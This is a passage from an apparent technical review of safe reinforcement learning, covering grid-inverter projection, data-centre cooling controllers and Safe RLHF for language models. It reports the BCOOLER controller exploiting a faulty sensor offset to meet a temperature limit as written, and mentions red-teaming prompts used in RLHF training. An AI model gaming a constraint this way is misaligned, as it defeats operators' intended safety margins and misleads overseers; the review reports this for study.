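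Chen and colleagues simulated a standard test network with 21 solar systems, using a week of second-by-second data from California. For each inverter, with active power p, reactive power q and rated capacity s, the limits are

0 ≤ p ≤ available solar power, and p² + q² ≤ s²

The voltage everywhere must also stay within 5 per cent of its nominal value. Since each inverter affects its neighbours' voltage, the program projects all the inverters' actions together. It uses a linear approximation of the grid with a known maximum error and tightens the voltage limits by that error.

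The voltage stayed within its limits on all 604,800 steps, even though the network started with random weights. A standard rule that adjusts only reactive power let the voltage leave those limits 22 per cent of the time, but wasted no solar power.

After a day of learning, the network wasted almost as little as the best possible controller for the linear model. An optimiser that used the exact equations wasted less, because it could go right up to the voltage limit. The network's extra waste therefore came from a safe set drawn smaller than safety requires. However, the exact optimiser took 1.02 seconds per decision, which is too slow for a controller that acts every second, while the network and the projection together took 13 milliseconds.

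### How projection works

At every step, the program solves an optimisation problem:

minimise ½ ‖u − û‖² subject to s(x, u) ≤ 0

Here û is the proposed action, u is the action to carry out, and an action u is safe in state x when s(x, u) ≤ 0. If the safe actions form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two safe actions is also safe, exactly one safe action is closest to û.

For example, take two houses on one power line, with 6 and 7 kilowatts of solar power available. The second house is further from the substation, so each of its kilowatts raises the voltage twice as much. Leaving reactive power aside, suppose that the voltage is acceptable as long as

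p₁ + 2p₂ ≤ 10

If the network proposes to deliver everything, (6, 7), the left-hand side is 20, which is 10 too high. The shortest way back to the boundary is at right angles to it, along the direction (1, 2). Moving back by one such step lowers the left-hand side by 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, so it takes two:

(6, 7) − 2 × (1, 2) = (4, 3)

The houses now deliver 7 kilowatts safely. They could deliver 8, at (6, 2), by curtailing only the second house, where each kilowatt uses up more of the voltage limit. The projection doesn't select this option because it minimises the change to the proposal, regardless of how much power is lost.

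### Learning with the projection in mind

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, analysed this loss. It can occur in Q-learning if the learner picks the action with the best Q-value and a program projects it afterwards. Their remedy is to drop the projection and search the safe actions directly:

maximise Q(x, u) subject to s(x, u) ≤ 0

In the example this gives (6, 2). The Q-learning update needs the same restriction, as it did with masking for the hot-water tank.

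This is consistent with Oh and colleagues' theorem about training under a filter. A learner trained with the projection in place can learn that proposing (6, 2) earns more than proposing (6, 7).

Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. They estimate how the return would change with each weight in the network, which is called the policy gradient, and change the weights accordingly. For a policy without randomness, Gros and colleagues show that the estimate needs an extra factor M:

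gradient = average of (effect of the weights on the proposal) × M × (effect of the executed action on the return)

M describes how the executed action responds to a change in the proposal. If the proposal is safe, the two change together and M has no effect. If the proposal lies beyond a straight boundary, M keeps the part of the change that runs along the boundary and removes the part at right angles to it. For the two houses, a change of (a, b) in the proposal (6, 7) changes the executed action by

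( (4a − 2b)/5, (b − 2a)/5 )

Suppose increasing one of the network's weights raises the first proposal by 1 kilowatt and the second by 3. An algorithm that leaves out M computes a gain of 4 kilowatts and increases the weight. But the first component of the executed action falls by 0.4 kilowatts and the second rises by 0.2, so the houses deliver 0.2 kilowatts less in total.

With a random policy, many proposals lead to the same executed action, so probability concentrates on the boundary of the safe set and the usual policy-gradient formula fails. Gros and colleagues prove that the algorithm can combine the probability of the original proposal with the result of the executed action. If the proposal (6, 7) is replaced by (4, 3) and the result is better than average, the update should make (6, 7) more likely. At least for policy-gradient methods, the proof supports recording the original action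 rather than the executed one, the choice disputed in the hot-water tank case.

### Action aliasing

The proposals (4.5, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 7) all become (4, 3). *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. All three earn the same reward, so the learner has no evidence that one is closer to being safe than another.

This can stop learning when the best action lies inside the safe set. Suppose the grid operator wants 2 kilowatts from each house, and the penalty is the squared distance from (2, 2). Starting from the proposal (6, 7), the correct gradient moves the executed action along the boundary from (4, 3) to (2.8, 3.6), the boundary point closest to the target. It stops there because any further improvement would have to go straight inwards, at right angles to the boundary, and M removes that direction.

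Even a simple limit on a single action can leave a learner without a gradient. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) trained learners to control a heat pump and replaced any output outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted value. Outputs outside the range then gave no gradient, so the researchers added a penalty to keep the network's outputs from going too far outside it.

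Chen and colleagues had used a similar remedy, adding the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the network's training loss. They recommend this unless the best action is certain to lie on the boundary, as it often does in heating.

### In the environment or in the policy?

A learning method can treat the projection as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. If it is part of the environment, as in the filtered MDP from the previous case, the learner has to discover its effect from experience. If it is the last layer of the policy, the algorithm calculates gradients through it, as Chen and colleagues did.

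Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the proposal or its projection counts as the action. For some algorithms with random policies, the individual updates are also identical, because these algorithms estimate only the value of each state, which doesn't depend on that choice.

The difference appears in algorithms with deterministic policies, which learn a critic, a network that estimates the return of each action. If the projection is in the policy, M always removes the direction between proposals that lead to the same action. If the projection is in the environment, an accurate critic gives all these proposals the same value, so the policy has no slope to follow between them. But a real critic is never perfectly accurate, and its errors may leave enough slope for learning to continue.

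When the projection is in the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

penalty = w × (distance between the proposed and executed actions)²

Chen and colleagues add the distance between the proposed action and the nearest safe one to the policy's training loss. Markgraf and colleagues object that such a loss covers only the current step and can move a proposed action to the boundary of the safe set but not inside it. They propose a second critic that predicts all future penalties, so that the policy also learns to avoid states where its actions would soon need correcting.

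They tested these options on four simulated tasks. In one, the learner controls a battery and a heat pump in a building with solar panels, and must keep the indoor temperature between 18 and 24 degrees. The reward falls as the electricity bill rises and as the temperature moves away from a preferred value. The table gives average returns for TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy. Values closer to zero are better, and the result for each remedy uses the best of four penalty weights.

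| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, projection in the policy did much worse than projection in the environment on three of the four tasks, partly because some training runs never converged. With a remedy, it did as well or better. But the results varied a lot between runs, and picking the best weight afterwards makes the remedies look better than they are. Calculating gradients through the projection also made training 3 to 12 times slower, and the building task was among the slowest. An engineer could reasonably start with the projection in the environment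 and move it into the policy only if the gain justifies the extra computing time.

The building results also show that a policy needing fewer interventions can perform worse. With the projection in the environment and a penalty weight of 1, the average number of interventions fell from 17 a day to none, but the return dropped from −16.1 to −23.1 because the learner had become too cautious in avoiding corrections.

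### When a random safe action works better

Projecting an unsafe action to the nearest safe one sometimes works less well than replacing it with a random safe action. Krasowski and colleagues tested both methods, along with masking, with five learning algorithms. All three methods kept a pendulum and a quadrotor safe. On the quadrotor, the harder task, random replacement earned the highest reward on average and needed the fewest interventions.

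They suggest several reasons. Projection puts the action on the boundary of the safe actions, which often leaves only a few safe actions for the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, the learner can have almost no choice. Small rounding errors also made some of the optimisation problems unsolvable, so the program needed a fallback. Random replacement explores the whole range of safe actions. The masking method excluded some safe actions because it could represent the safe set only as a box centred on the full range of actions.

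In these tests, recording the executed action made random replacement worse but improved projection. Krasowski and colleagues think it helped with projection because a projected action stays closer to what the policy would have chosen.

Both tasks involve balancing, so the goal lies well inside the safe set, but in heating and solar power the cheapest safe action is often on the boundary. In the example of the two houses, a random safe action would deliver about 4.4 kilowatts on average, compared with 7 for the projected action and 8 for the best one. The advantage of random replacement may therefore not carry over to energy systems. Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on more complex tasks, and their survey cites a study of an energy system in which a fixed fail-safe action did better than a random one.

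### Newer work on buildings and batteries

Several recent controllers combine these methods. *STEMS* (2025) coordinates energy use across buildings and projects any action that would break a battery, power or grid limit onto the nearest safe one. If no safe action exists, it stops charging the battery and reduces heating and cooling. *Reference-Free Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Friendly Tie-Line Power Shaping* (2026) controls an industrial site, using masking for discrete choices, such as which machine to run next, and projection for the power that flows in and out of storage.

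Using both masking and projection on the same action may be redundant. In *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection* (2026), a learner decided when to charge and discharge a battery. The projection never had to change an action when masking was on, but it often did when masking was off, which shows that the policy itself had not learned to respect the limits. A version with economic advice but no physical safeguard broke the limits on how quickly the battery's power may change.

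That study also compared the learner with predictive control, which uses a model to calculate a new plan at every step. Predictive control earned more in both test periods, although the $4.89 gap in one of them was smaller than the variation between training runs. It was also slightly faster, taking 1.5 milliseconds per decision compared with the learner's 2.5. The speed advantage Chen and colleagues found for a neural network therefore depends on how hard the alternative calculation is.

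Energy savings are hard to compare between studies because each study measures comfort differently. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, cites one controller that saved about 12 per cent of energy and changed comfort by less than 0.5 degrees. Another cut energy costs by up to 45 per cent but let the temperature deviate from its target by up to 1.2 degrees.

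Liebeskind and colleagues measured how much a heating controller's results depend on the way it handles comfort limits. They simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating, and compared predictive control with two learning algorithms. Each method minimised energy use plus a weight times the violation of the comfort limits, for twelve weights between 0.02 and 2. They also tried to enforce the limits as hard constraints, but no controller could meet them at every step, because the house had no cooling and might start outside the limits. In practice, they therefore used very large or automatically adjusted weights.

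At a weight of 2, the three methods differed by at most 2 per cent in energy use. Switching to the hard version raised energy use by 7 to 33 per cent and reduced violations. As the weight rose, the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour outside the comfort limits grew about a hundredfold.

These differences are larger than the 4 per cent saving over Gnu-RL in the Pittsburgh building. Much of that saving may have come from keeping the room at the bottom of its permitted temperature range, which another algorithm with the same comfort rule could also have done.

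## Data-centre cooling: saving electricity within temperature limits

Most of the learned controllers described so far have worked only in simulation. In data centres, such controllers have run real cooling equipment for months at a time, so their savings have been measured, although most of the figures come from the companies involved.

Servers turn the electricity they use into heat. Chillers and cooling towers produce cold water, which pumps send to air-cooling units in the server rooms. In each unit, a valve sets the flow of water and a fan blows cooled air into a "cold aisle" between two rows of servers. The air warms as it passes through the servers, leaves by a "hot aisle" and returns to the unit. A controller can adjust the fans and valves in the room, or the water temperatures, pumps and number of running chillers in the plant. It often does this through set points, which are target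 values for simpler controllers to maintain.

The aim is to minimise electricity use, and sometimes water use, while keeping temperature, humidity and air pressure within limits. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives permitted ranges of 18 to 30 degrees Celsius and 13 to 80 per cent relative humidity for most of the company's data centres. The equipment also has limits, such as a range of speeds for each fan.

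A program can guarantee the equipment limits by checking each command before sending it. The temperature limit is harder to guarantee because temperature also depends on the weather and the servers' workload, and nobody has an exact model of a server room. Operators treat this limit as a hard constraint, but the learned controllers below meet it only as far as their predictions are accurate, so other safeguards are needed for when the predictions are wrong.

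### From recommendations to direct control

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings to the operators. Neural networks trained on past sensor readings predicted the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break a limit.

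DeepMind reported a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy, equivalent to a 15 per cent cut in PUE overhead (the part of the PUE above 1). In a building with a PUE of 1.2, that cut in overhead lowers the PUE to 1.17 and total electricity use by 2.5 per cent. In its announcement, DeepMind describes the 40 per cent saving as consistent in one place and as "up to" 40 per cent in another, and the graph covers one typical day of testing.

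Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work, so Google let the program control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it works. Every five minutes, the program receives readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions, and picks the one that uses the least energy while meeting the safety constraints.

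The AI system discards any action whose effects it can't predict with confidence. It then checks the chosen action against the operators' list of constraints, and the building's local control system checks the action against its own constraints. If the AI system breaks a constraint anyway, it automatically makes a gradual transition to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and the ordinary rule-based controller takes over.

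At launch, the plants used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than before, and nine months later about 30 per cent less. These figures compare the plants with their own past performance, so changes in weather, workload or equipment may explain part of the gain, and nine months don't cover a full year of seasons. Gamble and Gao say they kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, but they don't estimate how much.

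### Predictive control after three hours of exploration

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) is about cooling the server floor of a large data centre, where dozens of air-cooling units each had their own PID controller, which adjusts a unit in response to nearby sensors. Because the controllers act independently, some units may do little while others run at full capacity.

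A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so one fan at full speed uses four times as much power as two fans at half speed, which together move about as much air. A controller that coordinates the cooling units can therefore save energy without reducing cooling.

The researchers replaced the local controllers with a linear model of the whole floor and a program that plans ahead:

next readings = Σ ( Aₖ × earlier readings + Bₖ × earlier settings ) + C × (server power and water temperature)

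The sum covers the last five steps of 30 seconds each. At every step, the program chooses the fan and valve settings for the next few steps that minimise

Σ q × (predicted reading − target)² + Σ r × (setting − lowest setting)²

As in the Pittsburgh building, the program carries out only the first step of each plan. Hard constraints limit the range of the fan and valve settings and how fast they may change, but the program can deviate slightly from the temperature and pressure targets if that saves enough energy.

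The program learned its model by changing the settings at random for three hours, in small steps and within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. A second model was trained on a week of logs from the PID controllers, 56 times as much data. Control with the second model cost 7 per cent more under similar conditions. The PID controllers had kept the temperature of the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset from that of the incoming water, so the second model may have learned this offset instead of the effect of the valves and fans.

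Lazic and colleagues then compared one day of predictive control with a week of PID control. Since cooling costs more when the servers are busy, they sorted the data by server load and water temperature. The costs below are in the units of the program's objective.

| Incoming water | Server load | PID | Predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 |
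| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All | All | 142.2 | 116.7 |

The program reduced the electricity and water bill by 6 per cent. The last row implies a saving of 18 per cent because it measures the objective, which only approximates the bill. The saving on the bill rose to about 9 per cent when the program directly controlled the temperature of the cold aisle instead of the air leaving each unit. The researchers call 9 per cent a potential saving and say that a precise figure would need longer experiments.

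### Filtering a hundred thousand actions

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's approach in more detail. It adapts the method from data centres to the chiller plant of a university campus and to a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The algorithm, BCOOLER, adjusts 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. The reward is minus the plant's energy use.

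The plant's managers and its supplier, Trane, had never had to write down all their requirements. The list grew to 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on measurements such as water temperature. BCOOLER first generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all 59 constraints on settings. Ten neural networks then predict the effects of each combination over the next 15 minutes, namely the average energy use and the highest or lowest value of each constrained measurement. With μ for the average of the ten predictions and σ for their standard deviation, the program applies two rules:

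keep an action only if μ + σ ≤ limit, for every constrained measurement

among the remaining actions, choose the lowest μ + σ for energy

Suppose the water may not exceed 7 degrees. One action has a predicted maximum of 6.8 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it passes at 6.9. Another has a lower prediction of 6.6 but a standard deviation of 0.5, so the program discards it at 7.1. The networks disagree most about settings that are rare in the data, which makes the filter stricter where the program knows least. (For a limit in the other direction, the program subtracts σ.)

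BCOOLER explores in 5 per cent of steps, picking at random from the actions that passed the filter and favouring those with low predicted energy use and high uncertainty. It retrains the networks every day with the new data.

This resembles masking, but the permitted actions come from learned predictions instead of a computed safe set. Luo and colleagues could not guarantee the constraints on measurements, and the operators tolerated small violations. A 15-minute look-ahead is also too short for some decisions. Chillers may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the team used rules written with engineers' help to decide how many chillers to run.

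If no action passed the filter, or a measurement broke its limit by more than the tolerated amount, the old rule-based controller took over automatically. The research team and Trane could also switch BCOOLER off. In every case, a person had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could resume control.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these tests as a real use of reinforcement learning in cooling. It doesn't count Google's data centres, because no public primary source establishes that their controller used reinforcement learning. However, Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

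### Measuring a saving on live equipment

Because a plant can run only one controller at a time, Luo and colleagues alternated the two daily for three months at each site, so that both had similar weather and demand. They left out the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller still affected the temperatures. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor conditions and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time the plant spent in it.

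Sorting the hours by condition matters even when the controllers run on alternate days. Suppose the old controller uses 300 kilowatt-hours in a cool hour and 500 in a hot one, while the new controller uses 270 and 480. The new controller then saves 10 per cent in cool hours and 4 per cent in hot ones. If three-quarters of its hours were cool and three-quarters of the old controller's were hot, the raw averages would be 322.5 and 450 kilowatt-hours, an apparent saving of 28 per cent. If the plant spent half its time in each condition, weighting the two savings equally would give a corrected figure of 7 per cent.

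BCOOLER used 9 per cent less electricity than the old controller at the university and 13 per cent less at the other building. The old controller was hard to beat because engineers had tuned it before the trial. The two controllers broke the constraints on measurements about equally often.

BCOOLER's savings over a whole year could be smaller than in the trials, especially in a hot climate. The trials took place in the months between warm and cool weather, and the savings were larger when it was cool and the load was low. On hot days with high demand, the equipment runs near full capacity, which leaves little to optimise. The savings also grew during the trials, possibly because of more data, software fixes or cooler weather. The team could not separate these causes, because testing each one would have needed another long trial.

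BCOOLER saved energy partly by making the cooling towers work harder so that the chillers, which use more power, did less. It also exploited a faulty sensor. The temperature limit applied to a sensor in the main pipe, which read 1.1 degrees lower than a sensor inside one chiller. BCOOLER therefore set that chiller 1.1 degrees above the limit, and the main sensor read exactly the limit. This met the limit as written, but the water would have been too warm if the main sensor had been the faulty one. The oil pump's controllers included a margin for such errors.

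### Learning from logs alone

BCOOLER experiments on the plant it controls, whereas an *offline* reinforcement learner trains only on records of what earlier controllers did. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the offline approach in a commercial data centre in China, in two server rooms that host a large video-sharing website. The controller sets the fan speed and valve opening of up to 11 air-cooling units every five minutes.

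The logs hold about 180,000 records from 20 months in Room A and about 140,000 from 15 months in Room B. Most of the settings in them fall within the narrow range that the PID controllers used. A learner may therefore overestimate the value of a setting that never occurs in the logs, such as fans at 30 per cent speed on a busy afternoon. This agent can't experiment, so it can't try the setting and correct the error.

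One of the method's two defences is a model of the room that connects each sensor to nearby sensors and cooling units, so the learner doesn't have to discover the layout from limited data. One part of the model predicts how the room changes over the next step, and another predicts the same step backwards in time. If the forward part predicts a rise of 0.3 degrees, the backward part should predict a fall of 0.3 degrees from the warmer state. A mismatch suggests that the model is unreliable for that state and action.

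The other defence is to keep the policy close to the logs. For a logged state s and action a, training maximises

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − mismatch

The middle term penalises settings that differ from the logged one. Suppose the logged fan speed is 70 per cent, there is no mismatch, and λQ rises by 10 for each percentage point the fan slows. Slowing it by x points then scores 10x − x², which is highest at x = 5, so the policy chooses 65 per cent. A larger λ lets the policy depart further from the logs but also gives more weight to any error in Q.

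Temperature enters only through the reward:

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ (fan speed)³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + e^(T − 25)) − β₃ Σ (valve opening) − β₄ Σ (a similar term for the air leaving each unit)

T, the temperature at a sensor in the cold aisle, should not exceed 25 degrees. Before weighting, the penalty for each sensor is 0.13 at 23 degrees, 0.69 at 25 and 2.13 at 27. It rises smoothly through the limit, so it is an ordinary penalty, not a hard constraint. The operator instead limited the risk by letting the policy control only 4 units at first, then 6, and finally all of them, while the remaining units stayed under PID control. The program also averaged each command with the previous four to avoid abrupt changes.

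### What the 14 to 21 per cent covers

Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent and no violation of the temperature limit in more than 2,000 hours of operation. They measure efficiency as the energy used by the air-cooling units divided by the energy used by the servers:

| Units under the learned policy | Dates in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PID only) | 5–6 May | 4.42%, 4.32% | 6.03%, 6.04% |
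| 4 | 7–9 May | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| 6 | 23–29 September | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| All | A: 11–12 November; B: 30 October–1 November | 3.40% | 4.85% |

The saving covers the power used by the air-cooling units, including their fans, but not the chillers, pumps or cooling towers. Zhan and colleagues note that cooling typically takes 30 to 40 per cent of a data centre's energy, but the units in this trial used only 4 to 6 per cent as much energy as the servers. The full system saved about 6 kilowatts in Room A and 7 in Room B, roughly 1 per cent of the servers' consumption.

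The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further, which could have moved some of the energy use to the chillers. To check this, the researchers compared the pump speed and the temperature of the incoming water before and after the policy took over all the units, and found that both hardly changed. They did not measure the energy use of the whole plant.

The May comparison, which gives savings of 14 to 18 per cent, is the most convincing in the table because the controllers ran on consecutive days, at similar hours and under similar loads. The figures of 20 and 21 per cent come from comparing one to two days in autumn, including nights, with a few daytime hours of PID control in May. The water-side check also showed a clear drop in the ratio when the policy took over in autumn, so the improvement was real, but its exact size is less certain.

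A longer test in Room B ran the learned policy on four units for two weeks in June, then PID control for two weeks in July. The policy used less energy at every server load, and the saving grew with load. BCOOLER showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because its chillers were close to their maximum, whereas the air-cooling units still had spare capacity. Both controllers kept the cold aisles below 25 degrees.

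These results all come from two rooms in one building. The data centre's operator, Global Data Solutions, helped fund the study, and four of its employees are co-authors.

The operator would not allow risky methods in the live rooms, so Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms in a small test room with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22 degrees. They ran each method, including the predictive control of Lazic and colleagues, for six hours at each of three loads. Zhan and colleagues' policy was the most efficient and never exceeded the limit. Two other learning methods used little energy but let the cold aisle get too warm.

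### How much the limits cost

None of these studies ran the same controller on live equipment under two different temperature limits, so none directly measured how much extra electricity a stricter limit requires. Some indirect evidence suggests that other restrictions add more to electricity use than the temperature limit does.

In the Chinese data centre, the cold aisles stayed well below 25 degrees, and in one two-day comparison they were slightly cooler under the learned policy than under PID control. The limit would therefore have allowed warmer aisles. In the small test room, multiplying the temperature penalty by 5 or 10 had no consistent effect on energy use. The requirement to stay near the logged settings may have restricted the policy more.

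BCOOLER lost savings because some of its constraints were stricter than the managers intended. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted action. At other times, the old controller saved energy with actions that BCOOLER's constraints did not allow. Luo and colleagues found these cases by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and worked with Trane to relax the constraints.

A limit can also apply to the wrong quantity. Lazic and colleagues gained their extra saving, from 6 to 9 per cent, partly by regulating the temperature in the cold aisle, where the servers take in air, instead of using the temperature of the air leaving the cooling units as a substitute.

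### What logs leave out

Training on logs is safer than exploring because it doesn't involve trying untested actions on the equipment. But the logs may not contain the evidence needed to improve on the old controller. For example, if a pump always ran at one speed, even a large log won't show what happens at other speeds.

Luo and colleagues ran into this problem with almost a year of logs from the rule-based controller. Their networks predicted energy use accurately while ignoring the settings, because the settings hardly varied. An ordinary accuracy test did not detect this, so the team wrote tests that changed one setting at a time, such as the number of chillers, and compared the predicted effect with the one engineers expected. Even after the team chose the inputs more carefully, the networks could not learn how the condenser pumps affected energy use. The team eventually discarded the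 old logs and trained only on BCOOLER's own data, although there was only about a tenth as much of it.

Zhan and colleagues had more success with PID logs, perhaps because theirs covered a longer period and their model included the layout of the room. Their policy still tends, by design, to stay near past behaviour. They suggest retraining every few months on new logs, which could gradually widen the range of settings, since each policy adds its own to the data. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) takes a similarly cautious approach, proposing only very small adjustments based on a year of records from the Frontier supercomputer.

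Meta fills the gaps in its logs with a simulator based on the physics of the building. Starting from real past conditions, the program simulates different airflow settings and trains the policy on those with the best results. This method can cover conditions that have never occurred and new buildings that have no logs. The policy has controlled the airflow in one region since 2021. On average it has cut the energy use of the supply fans by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent, and Meta was extending it to other data centres in 2024. By the cube rule, cutting a fan's airflow by about 7 per cent saves 20 per cent of its energy. Zhan and colleagues object that accurate simulators are expensive to build and calibrate, and that a policy trained in a poor one may fail on the real equipment.

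### Deployments in 2026

Newer systems increasingly control cooling without an operator approving each action, but there is little public evidence about them. In June 2026 the supplier FLUIX AI (2026) announced that its software had controlled cooling at the TenHats data centre in Tennessee for several months, staying within limits set by the operators and without breaching the service agreement. The reported saving of 0.4 megawatt-hours a day (an average of about 17 kilowatts) is modelled. The company also reports a 6.6 per cent improvement in PUE.

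The 6.6 per cent reduction applies to the whole PUE, whereas the 15 per cent DeepMind reported applies only to the overhead, so the smaller percentage can be the larger saving. In a building with a PUE of 1.5, a 6.6 per cent reduction lowers it to 1.40, which removes a fifth of the overhead. Cutting the overhead by 15 per cent would lower the PUE only to 1.425.

AI servers often use liquid cooling, and their heat output can change faster than a temperature sensor responds. Phaidra's *Breakthrough AI-driven liquid cooling management* describes a learned controller that reacts to the racks' power use before the liquid warms up. According to the company, the controller cut the response delay from minutes to under 10 seconds in tests on live NVIDIA and CoreWeave systems. A faster response could let operators run closer to the temperature limit.

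Researchers are also combining cooling with the scheduling of computing work. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) reports cooling savings of up to 31.2 per cent in simulations and experiments on real systems, without slowing responses to users. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) tested its controller only in a detailed simulation of a real data centre.

Google's 40 per cent saving is still the industry's best-known benchmark after a decade. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, notes that studies rarely connect the accuracy of their predictions to the energy actually saved. An operator who wants a reliable figure could run Luo and colleagues' alternating-day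 test for a full year and meter the whole plant.

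## Language models: helpful answers under a limit on harm

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a constrained MDP. The state is the user's prompt plus the answer so far, an action is the next token, and the model is the policy. The next state is the old text with the new token added, so engineers don't have to estimate transition probabilities as they do for a server room. The hard part is recognising a failure, because no instrument measures whether an answer is harmful the way a thermometer measures whether a server room is too warm.

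*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) proposes learning a measure of harm from people's judgements, then training the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm under a limit.

### Training from human feedback

After training on large amounts of text, a language model can continue a passage plausibly, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Developers usually then train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and many follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

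In RLHF, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score R that predicts these choices:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers the first is 50 per cent, and when the first leads by 2 points, it is 88 per cent. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that maximising the score alone tends to make the answers worse. Training therefore also subtracts from the score a penalty for moving away from the original model.

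Ordinary RLHF asks people for one overall preference between answers, even when helpfulness and safety conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer follows the request better, but a refusal is safer. Each person has to weigh the two privately, and the reward model learns some mixture of everyone's weights, which amounts to a penalty method with a weight that nobody chose.

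### Two ratings and one limit

Dai and colleagues asked 70 trained annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation and financial crime. They then ranked the answers once for each quality. They agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall ranking.

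The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way. The safety judgements train a harm model C (the paper's "cost model"), which minimises

−log σ( C(worse) − C(better) ) − log σ( s₁ C(worse) ) − log σ( s₂ C(better) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and "worse" is the more harmful answer of the pair. The labels s₁ and s₂ are +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term gives the more harmful answer the higher score. The other two push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so a numerical limit on C is meaningful.

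Ideally, every answer to every prompt would score zero or less. That would be a hard constraint, and Dai and colleagues considered it too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They limited the average instead:

maximise E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ d

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and d is the budget. Training uses the Lagrangian method from the Safety Gym case, except that it updates the logarithm of the price:

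ln λ ← ln λ + α λ ( C̄ − d )

C̄ is a moving average of recent harm scores and α is a step size. If α is 0.04 and average harm is 2 points over the limit, a penalty weight of 1 rises by 8 per cent, while a weight of 5 rises by 49 per cent. The weight never reaches zero, so harm always has some effect on training.

### Three rounds of training

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that gave harmful answers to about half of the test prompts. In each round, the current model wrote three to six answers per prompt and the annotators rated them. The researchers then trained new reward and harm models on the ratings and fine-tuned the language model. From the second round on, they also tried to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming) and added the prompts that worked. The budget d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

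The share of answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Helpfulness rose by 364 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, which means that people would prefer the new model's answer about 89 per cent of the time. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, was weak even in 2023, so it had a lot of room to improve on both measures.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable weight. Seven values across that range are too few to rule out fixed weights, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returned to a fixed penalty.

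The method also works on newer models. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues report that it raised the share of safe answers given by Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, from 55 to 93 per cent. They measured safety with the learned harm model rather than human ratings. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images and reports gains of about 34 per cent in both safety and helpfulness.

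### An average limit on a learned measure

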